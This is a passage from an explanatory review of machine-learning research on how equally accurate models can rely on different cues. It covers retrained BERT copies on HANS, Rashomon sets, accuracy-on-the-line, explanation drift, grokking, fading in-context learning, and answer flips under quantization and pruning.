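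The evidence from medical images is more mixed. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera not in their training data than on the ordinary test. Only 287 photographs came from that camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the greater variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly well-calibrated probabilities on the four familiar cameras but quite different ones on the fifth. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied in accuracy within groups of patients with the same skin type. Two groups stood out. Noise could explain the variation in one (p = 0.29) but was a less likely explanation in the other (p = 0.03).

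### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, used a stress test that targets particular shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

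In MNLI, sentence pairs that share many words tend to be implications. A model can therefore do well by answering "implies" whenever the words overlap, without working out who did what to whom. The researchers tested for this with HANS, a challenge set that targets three such rules:

- *Lexical overlap*: a sentence implies any sentence made from its words.
- *Subsequence*: a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words.
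- *Constituent*: a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it.

For each rule, HANS has some pairs where the rule gives the right answer and others where it gives the wrong one. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept, although under the constituent rule it would. A model that strictly follows a rule scores 100% on the first kind of pair and 0% on the second, while guessing scores 50% on both.

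All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on pairs where the lexical-overlap rule fails. The table shows the results for each sentence pattern.

| First sentence | False conclusion | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
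| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Every copy scored at least 93% on the pairs where the overlap rule is right, so the copies that scored well where the rule is wrong didn't do so by rarely answering "implies". The copies therefore differed in how much they relied on word overlap. Few of them had properly learned the grammar, since the average score on the pairs where the rule is wrong was 28%, well below chance.

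The copies varied much less on the other two rules, scoring 1–14% where the subsequence rule fails and 3–24% where the constituent rule fails. Nearly every copy learned to rely on these two rules, so the data, the pretrained model or the training method must strongly favour them. Only the degree of reliance on lexical overlap depended largely on chance.

Even comparing the copies' answers on each MNLI example would have given little warning of their differences. Two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526. This is close to decision-basis multiplicity, because the copies mostly gave the same answers but had learned different rules.

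*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues that found a similar split in the weights of the same 100 copies. Dividing the copies by their scores on the lexical-overlap pairs gave almost the same two groups as dividing them by *loss basin*. Two copies are in the same basin if a path between their weights stays at low loss. Copies in one basin used grammar relatively well, while those in the other treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words.

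McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would vary even more if BERT's pretraining were also repeated. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times. MNLI scores again stayed within about one point. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected HANS scores, and the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was only 0.07. Scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated, so a copy that avoids one shortcut may still use another.

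The researchers also fine-tuned these five models to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured their reliance on gender stereotypes. They compared a model's similarity score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its score when "a man" replaced "a woman", and repeated this with other occupations. In some fine-tuned copies, the difference closely followed the real share of women in each occupation (a correlation of 0.7), and in others much less closely (0.3). Accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of this correlation (a rank correlation of 0.21), so a model could be accurate without relying heavily on the stereotype.

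### Varying one source of randomness at a time

A new seed usually changes several things. Apicella and colleagues separated three of them: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to discourage overfitting. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of these varied, and other pools of 100 in which all three did. They repeated this for each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes, for a total of 80 pools and 8,000 networks. Three datasets were tables of numbers describing spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, and the other two, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, contained small images.

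From each pool they kept the networks whose test accuracy was within a tolerance ε of the best, with ε between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. This is an *empirical Rashomon set*, because it contains only the good models that these training runs happened to reach. They measured disagreement within each set by its *ambiguity*:

Ambiguity = share of test cases on which at least two models in the set give different answers.

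A case counts as ambiguous if even one model gives a different prediction, so ambiguity can be much higher than the disagreement between a typical pair of models. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy was about 86%, two models can disagree on at most about 28% of cases, but ambiguity reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was about 93%, ambiguity was usually below 20%.

To study the decision basis, the researchers looked only at pairs of models that gave the same answer to the same input. A feature attribution method ranked the input features for each model, and the researchers compared the top of the two rankings:

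Top-k overlap = (number of features in both models' top k) / k.

They set k at 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of all features. An overlap of 1 means the two lists are identical. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top-10% lists by chance. They repeated the comparison with four attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation and *occlusion*, which covers part of an input and measures how the output changes.

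On the tabular data, varying the order of examples usually gave the largest Rashomon sets, followed by dropout, and varying the starting weights gave the smallest. But a larger Rashomon set does not imply more disagreement. Networks with different starting weights had the highest ambiguity and generally the lowest attribution overlap. Varying everything at once gave much the same results as varying the starting weights alone.

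This finding comes from comparing pools made in different ways. Within one pool, raising ε can only add models to the set, so ambiguity can never fall. A plausible reason the pools differ is that networks with the same starting weights tend to end up near one another, so many of them are good, but in similar ways. This explanation has limits, because the runs in the BERT study shared nearly all their starting weights and still learned different rules.

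The differences between sources were smaller for images than for tables. Apicella and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the images or the network design, because they used one design for all the tables and another for all the images. They also caution that low overlap does not prove that two models have different mechanisms, and some of it may come from the attribution method. All four attribution methods showed the same broad pattern, so the ranking of the three sources is less likely to be an artefact of any one method.

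### When a tuning choice selects the explanation

Deliberate choices can have the same effect as random ones. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from DNA. Many genetic variants fall into clusters so strongly correlated that any one variant can represent its whole cluster, and each model used a different selection of representatives. The models performed similarly on British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was 0.135.

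Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, examined a choice that most developers make routinely. The models were logistic regressions that distinguished tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using a public collection of cancer data. Training such a model means choosing weights w that minimise

C × (total log loss) + ½ × (sum of the squared weights).

The second term penalises large weights, and a small C makes this penalty strong. A gene's weight depends mainly on how well that gene separates the classes by itself when the penalty is very strong, but also on what other genes already contribute when it is weak.

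Bensmail fitted 10,000 models, using 100 penalty strengths (values of C) on each of 100 divisions of the data. Mean accuracy was 98.4%, and models with strong and weak penalties differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points on average. But the strongly and weakly penalised models ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly penalised models, and in none for weakly penalised ones. Another gene, CCK, was among the top 50 in 2 divisions for strongly penalised models and 87 for weakly penalised ones. Because a linear model's weights are its whole mechanism, these differences are harder to attribute to the explanation method than differences between neural networks.

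Researchers often try a range of values for C, average the resulting explanations and report the top genes as a panel. Bensmail simulated this practice. A typical panel shared 41 of its 50 genes with one of the fitted models, and the centre of the researcher's range largely determined which one (a rank correlation of 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers). None of 50 panels from a conventional range included HMGCS2. Such panels included about 3 of the 11 genes found only in the most strongly penalised models, but centring the range on those models raised the number to about 9.

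Averaging can also produce a panel that matches no model. Bensmail reconstructed a published biomarker study and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged panel, and no gene in the panel appeared in all 20 refits. However, some pipelines are more consistent. When only the seed varied, ensembles of decision trees trained on the tumour data mostly gave the same explanation.

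### Accuracy on the line

A serious objection to drawing broad conclusions from these studies is that in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy very closely under many natural shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, after rescaling both with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

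The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection of similar images, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. The figure was 99.6% for 219 ImageNet models tested on a re-collected ImageNet test set, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. Where this pattern holds, the model with the best in-distribution (ID) score is the best choice for the new data, and variation between equally accurate copies is a minor concern.

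Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why the line appears. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

If α/γ is 0.7, for example, a model with 95% ID accuracy falls to about 87.5%, and one with 90% falls to about 81.5%. All the models lose accuracy, but their ranking by accuracy stays the same.

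The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to whatever a given model relies on, so no model loses much more accuracy than another. But when a shortcut fails, the shift removes a cue that some models depend on. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. Even with no adversary, a new set of photographs without copyright tags would have much the same effect on a model that depends on them.

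The line also conflicts less with the retraining studies than it seems to, because it covers models of widely differing accuracy, whereas retrained copies all fall near a single point on it. The line can fit the overall trend almost perfectly even if copies near one point vary by a few tenths of a percentage point, as the ResNet-50 copies did on ObjectNet. Within such a narrow range, ID accuracy may not predict OOD accuracy at all, even if every copy is close to the line. A weak correlation among copies therefore matters only if their OOD scores also differ substantially, as they did on HANS and on pixelated images.

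Even when models' in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracies fall close to a straight line, the models may rely on different cues. If the true cue and a shortcut both remain reliable after the data shift, a model that uses the true cue can have the same ID and OOD accuracy as one that uses the shortcut.

### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues themselves found clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the OOD test images come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after the researchers averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so random seeds were not the only cause. Artificially altering the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

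The line also fit poorly when the researchers added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, explaining only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. This fits their theory, which predicts a line when a shift rescales the variation in the data evenly in every direction.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports several real datasets on which models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy had lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Studies often use ID accuracy to decide which models to keep, and on such datasets they would discard the models that do best after the shift. A survey that selects models this way could therefore miss exceptions to the usual trend of ID and OOD accuracy rising together.

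Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one way this can happen. If some training labels are wrong, a model can raise its in-distribution score by fitting them, and it may use irrelevant features to do so. Those features then cause errors when their values shift. The researchers prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of linear classifiers under these conditions. They add that shortcuts make the problem worse by drawing the model away from the more complex true signal, which leaves more features for it to misuse.

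Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question whether the benchmarks that produce the line test for shortcuts at all. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that many popular benchmarks do not include the kind of shift that makes a shortcut harmful. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a criterion for a proper test, which is that the link between the non-causal cue and the label must reverse or become much weaker in the OOD data. This criterion keeps the argument from being circular, because it does not define a proper test as one that breaks the line. Benchmarks that meet it do not show a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. The argument limits what can be concluded from the line, but it does not show how often real shifts meet the criterion.

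A benchmark's average score can also hide harmful shifts that the benchmark contains. Suppose model A has 85% accuracy at one hospital and model B has 90% because it also uses a shortcut. At a second hospital, the shortcut still works for 80% of patients, and the models score 85% and 90% on them. For the other 20%, the shortcut misleads model B, which scores 70% while model A scores 85%. Model B's overall accuracy at the second hospital is 86%, so it still looks like the better model, although it is 15 points less accurate for that 20% of patients.

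In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method to search for such groups, and found them in widely used benchmarks. A deliberate search for exceptions is likely to turn up some by chance, so it matters that the examples in these groups also shared recognisable features. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the work included models that diagnose illness from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there was high.

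## Studies of one model over time: training, fine-tuning and compression

Retraining studies compare separate models. To see whether a single model's reasons change, researchers save copies of it, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. They run every checkpoint on the same inputs, the *probe set*, so that differences in the decision basis between checkpoints cannot come from different inputs. They also need to know how much their measurements vary when the model has not changed. Researchers can study compression the same way, by comparing the model before and after it is compressed.

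### Explanation drift during fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a narrower task. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs (passes through the training data). The two tasks were deciding whether a film review was positive and deciding whether a sentence answered a question. After each epoch, Dhayalkar used a gradient-based attribution method to score every token (a word or piece of a word) in the same 500 validation examples. He took the absolute value of each score, then scaled the scores so that they added up to 1 for each example.

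The *explanation drift* of example x at epoch t is

d_t(x) = 1 − ρ(E_t(x), E_{t−1}(x)),

where E_t(x) is the list of scaled scores after epoch t and ρ is the Spearman rank correlation. This is 1 if the two lists put the tokens in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In a four-token sentence, for example, swapping the two most important tokens gives ρ = 0.8 and a drift of 0.2. The average over the probe set is D_t.

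This measure can miss a large change because ρ compares only the order. A token that already ranks first can go from 30% of the total attribution to 90% without causing any drift. Dropping the signs also hides a token's switch from supporting an answer to opposing it.

Dhayalkar then defined the *reasoning stabilization point* as the first epoch t for which

(D_t + D_{t+1})/2 ≤ τ,

where the threshold τ is the median of all the drift values in the run. It came at epoch 3 in every run, across two models, two tasks, two training conditions and three random seeds. That looks like a strikingly regular finding, but it follows from the definition.

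Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, their median is the average of the middle two, so τ = (D₃ + D₄)/2. At epoch 2, the left side of the condition is (D₂ + D₃)/2, which is greater than τ because D₂ is greater than D₄. At epoch 3, it is (D₃ + D₄)/2, which equals τ. The condition therefore first holds at epoch 3 for every steadily falling curve, including one with values of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, where the order of the tokens is still changing a great deal at the end.

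The result is epoch 3 whenever D₂ is the largest value and D₂ + D₃ is greater than D₄ + D₅, even if the curve does not fall steadily. The result also depends on how long the researcher trains the model. A steadily falling curve would give epoch 6 in a ten-epoch run and epoch 11 in a twenty-epoch run. A threshold fixed in advance, such as a drift of 0.1, would have let the data determine the epoch.

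The remaining evidence is the drift curves and the accuracy figures. The drift curves dropped early in training, so the attributions changed most at the start. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy at epoch 3 was between 0.2 and 1.0 points below its peak, so it changed little after that. Neither observation shows that the models' reasons settled at a particular moment.

In the second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by adding an artificial token to the start of 80% of the training examples, using one token for each label. The validation examples had no such tokens. The table shows peak validation accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

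| Model and task | Ordinary training | Training with planted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 91.2% | 89.9% |
| DistilBERT, questions | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| MiniLM, film reviews | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| MiniLM, questions | 91.4% | 88.8% |

Dhayalkar also measured the planted token's share of attribution in 200 training examples containing it. In the one seed plotted, this share peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed high. He concludes that attributions can reveal a shortcut that accuracy does not show.

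The experiment supports this only in part. The validation set was out-of-distribution (OOD) for these models, since most of their training examples had a planted token and none of the validation examples did. Accuracy on it was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than after ordinary training, so the score did reflect some harm, although a developer with no ordinary model for comparison might not have noticed. Dhayalkar did not swap the planted tokens to see whether the answers followed them, so the only evidence that the models relied on them comes from the attribution method. Stable attributions also don't show that a model is using the right evidence. If the token's share of attribution does peak near epoch 3, a developer who stopped at the stabilization point would be choosing a checkpoint from about when the model depended most on the shortcut.

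### Hidden change before sudden generalisation

The clearest case of a mechanism changing while a score stays flat is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later suddenly starts to do well on new data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. Its training accuracy soon reached 100%, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

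The researchers worked out how the finished network adds. It uses the Clock algorithm, turning each number into angles at five *key frequencies*. Removing any one of the five raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies made the network slightly better. They then went back to the earlier checkpoints with two measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the Clock algorithm takes shape.
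- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network's correct answers come to depend on them.

| Epochs | Training and test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

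For about 8,000 epochs, neither the training score nor the test score changed while the network moved from memorised answers to a general algorithm. This is stronger evidence than a shift in attributions because the researchers intervened on the mechanism and measured the effect on the output. *Weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, seems to drive the change. The general algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, and the networks did not grok this task without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

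The method has a serious limitation as an early warning. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to track only because they had already analysed the finished network, so someone watching it at epoch 5,000 would have needed to guess the algorithm first. They say that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

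### In-context learning that fades

Grokking replaces a narrow solution with a more general one, but longer training can also do the reverse. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a task that two strategies could solve equally well. Each input contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to be labelled. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label (*in-context learning*). Each character also had the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters and ignore the examples (*in-weights learning*).

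Since the training score does not distinguish between these strategies, the researchers built two further tests. In one, they randomly relabelled the characters 0 or 1 for each input, so only in-context learning could score above 50%. In the other, none of the eight examples matched the ninth image, so only memorised labels could help.

Accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then declined, while training accuracy was 100% and the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. In-context learning also faded when they changed the network's depth, added more characters, or replaced the images with word representations from a language model. Penalising large weights more heavily slowed the decline and may prevent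 it.

A behavioural test caught this change, but only because the researchers knew both strategies in advance. The tests were worse at identifying the strategy that replaced in-context learning. Accuracy on the memorisation test rose very slowly, which is odd if the network had simply switched to memorised labels. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, that the final strategy is a hybrid that uses both the weights and the context. It shares some internal components with in-context learning, which could not emerge quickly without the hybrid in their set-up. A test designed for pure memorisation would probably underrate such a hybrid.

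### Grammar rules that come and go

A network may also fail to settle on any one rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network can move the first auxiliary verb to the front (a linear rule) or use the sentence structure to find the main verb's auxiliary and move that (a hierarchical rule). Both give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" All the training and in-distribution test questions fit both rules. The out-of-distribution test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't". A network that always uses the hierarchical rule scores 100% on this test, and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%.

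The researchers trained networks with 50 random seeds for 300,000 steps and tested each of them every 2,000 steps. They measured how unstable a run was by its *total variation*:

TV = average of |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}| over all checkpoints,

where Acc_t is OOD accuracy at checkpoint t. A run that alternated between 20% and 80% would have a TV of 0.6, and a run that never changed would have a TV of 0.

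ID accuracy was stable throughout training and reached 100% with every seed. In some runs, OOD accuracy was just as stable, and these runs all ended at either 100% or 0%. In others, it rose and fell throughout training. The seed therefore affected both which rule a network learned and whether the network kept changing how it treated the same sentences.

The training data affected which rule the networks learned and how stable the runs were. Besides the questions, the networks had statements to copy. Some of these could contain *centre-embedded* clauses, which come between a subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule without such statements, but most did when nearly all the statements were of this kind. Mixtures of simple and centre-embedded statements produced more unstable runs. Stability also depended on how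 many different sentence structures the copied statements had. With fewer than 5, the networks were stable because they had memorised the structures. With 5 to 20 they were often unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on a rule.

OOD accuracy is an average, so a network that scores 50% may not be halfway between two rules. The networks that had memorised structures applied the hierarchical rule to the structures they had seen and failed on new ones. A swing in the average might also come from a few types of sentence. The experiment used artificial grammars with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to larger models. However, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) also describes this kind of delayed change, with networks acquiring the hierarchical rule long after their accuracy on familiar data has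 levelled off.

### Language models after their accuracy levels off

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for similar changes in language models trained on ordinary text. One was Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters and many published checkpoints. Its accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens of training to over 90% after 4 billion, then stayed stable up to 286 billion.

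A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that splits a model's internal activations into many features, some of which people can interpret. If researchers trained one for each checkpoint, they would get separate lists of features with no obvious way to match them. Bayazit and colleagues instead used a *crosscoder*, which learns one shared list for several checkpoints. They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, and divided that effect among the checkpoints:

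share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effects| at all checkpoints).

The table gives the shares for three features of Pythia-1B.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Accuracy was stable between the second and third checkpoints, but the features behind it changed. The share of a feature's effect that occurs at each checkpoint does not measure its overall importance, since a feature with a tiny effect can still have 99% of that effect at one checkpoint. The researchers inferred what each feature does from the text that activates it most, and the features only approximate the model's activations.

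It is also unclear whether the model's overall way of solving the task changed. Tigges (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. Different *attention heads* (the components that move information between words) took over parts of a task at different times, and the number of components involved fluctuated considerably, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Counting changed features or heads therefore tends to overstate how much a model's reasons have changed.

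### Compression and flipped answers

Companies often compress a model after training so that it costs less to run. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 4 or 8 instead of 16, and *pruning* removes weights or whole layers. Companies usually evaluate the compressed copy by checking whether it keeps its benchmark score.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this check can miss by counting *flips*, answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Removing a model's last layers one by one increased flips almost linearly but barely changed accuracy. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by another 20–40% on multiple-choice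 tests.

Compression can correct nearly as many of a model's answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the *top margin*, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama2-70b's average margin was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

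Suppose a model with those rates gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right. Compression would make about 30 right answers wrong and change about 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 changed to the correct option, the model would gain about 18 right answers. About 48 answers would then flip between right and wrong, but accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points. The gains and losses would be even closer to equal if the correct option were often the model's second choice.

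A later paper, *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026), found an even closer balance in *reward models*, which score a language model's responses and are used to train it. Quantizing one reward model to 4 bits changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy only fell from 88.41% to 88.38%. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found that quantized language models made different decisions from the originals at every level of compression.

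Some answers change for reasons unrelated to compression. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models that choose from a fixed list of options. Restarting the server, switching serving software or changing how requests were grouped changed between 0% and 0.92% of the answers on 2,400 decisions. Compressing the models to 4 bits changed between 3.5% and 5.8%, so most of those changes were effects of compression. On the full set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the larger model got 436 answers wrong that the original had got right, yet its total score differed by only six questions.

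### From changed answers to changed reasons

A flip proves that the compressed model behaves differently on that input, but not that it relies on different evidence. For example, a classifier that identifies horses only by shape might be almost undecided about a blurred picture. Rounding its weights could change its answer even if it still relied only on shape. Decisions can flip even when the model stays the same. Restarting a server with an unchanged 4-bit model flipped as many as 22 of the 2,400 decisions.

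Shewale and colleagues tested how far simple noise can explain the flips. Let m be the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses, and let σ be the typical size of the change that quantization makes to m. If the changes are random and follow a bell curve, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A decision with a margin of one σ flips about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of two σ about 2% of the time. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below two σ. The formula somewhat overestimated the total number of flips in every case. It did worse for language models used as judges, and for one of them it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip when 37.6% did.

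So noise can account for most flips in reward models, but the models' reasons may still have changed, because a small shift from one cue to another would also flip the closest decisions first. An absence of flips wouldn't rule out a change either, since two models that rely on different cues give identical answers when those cues always agree. To find out whether compression changes a model's reasons, researchers have to test for a particular change or directly compare the evidence behind the answers.

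In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested whether compression makes a model that answers questions about pictures depend less on the picture. The model, LLaVA, answered 9,000 yes/no questions about objects in photographs, and compressing it with 4-bit quantization changed 265 of its answers. To measure the effect of removing the picture, the researchers also ran the original model with the picture's internal representation replaced by a fixed average. For each question, they calculated how much compression changed the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores, and divided that by how much removing the picture changed it. A result of 0 means that compression did not move the gap towards its no-picture value, and 1 means that it moved the gap all the way there.

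The average score shift was 0.009 at 8 bits and 0.076 at 4 bits. These shifts were real, but they did not show that the compressed model relied less on the picture. Of the flipped answers, 42.6% matched the answer the model gave without the picture, compared with 42.7% in a shuffled control. Removing the picture also affected the compressed model at least as strongly as the original.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and compared the most important tokens before and after. They identified these tokens with LIME, which deletes random parts of an input and fits a simple model to the effect on the output. Removing one layer usually left the list of top tokens almost unchanged, but the list differed more from the original as they removed more layers.

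The researchers also measured *comprehensiveness*, the average fall in the model's confidence when the top tokens are deleted, and *sufficiency*, the average fall when only the top tokens are kept. If the top tokens drive the answer, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. The table shows the results for Llama-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
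|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 82.3% | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 80.0% | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 80.7% | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing one layer left accuracy unchanged, but the tokens LIME identified as important mattered far less. With four layers removed, both measures were again close to their original values. The model with one layer removed may have drawn on a wider range of tokens, or LIME may have been worse at finding the ones it used. Both measures also depend on the model's confidence, which pruning changes. Tropeano and colleagues therefore conclude, more cautiously, that the explanations became less faithful, rather than that the model's reasons changed.

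Image classifiers differ widely in how well their explanations survive compression. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), the correlation between LIME maps before and after 4-bit quantization was 0.984 for DenseNet-161, 0.556 for ResNet-18 and 0.283 for MobileNet-V2. LIME's results vary somewhat even between runs on the same model, so the low correlations partly reflect noise in the method. The high correlation for DenseNet-161 is easier to interpret, because noise is unlikely to make two different maps agree so closely.

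Sparse autoencoders allow a similar comparison inside a language model. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes training one on the original model, applying it unchanged to the compressed copy, and measuring how closely each feature's activity matches on the same text. Some features can change substantially while *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, changes little. A low match shows that the internal representation has changed. To test whether the answers depend on that feature, researchers can disable it in both versions and compare the effects.

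## Field evidence: how shortcuts in real systems were found

In field cases, a system already scores well on real data before someone discovers what it uses to make its decisions. Many of the best-documented cases come from medical imaging, where hospitals differ in ways unrelated to disease.

### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a patient-care network in Indiana.

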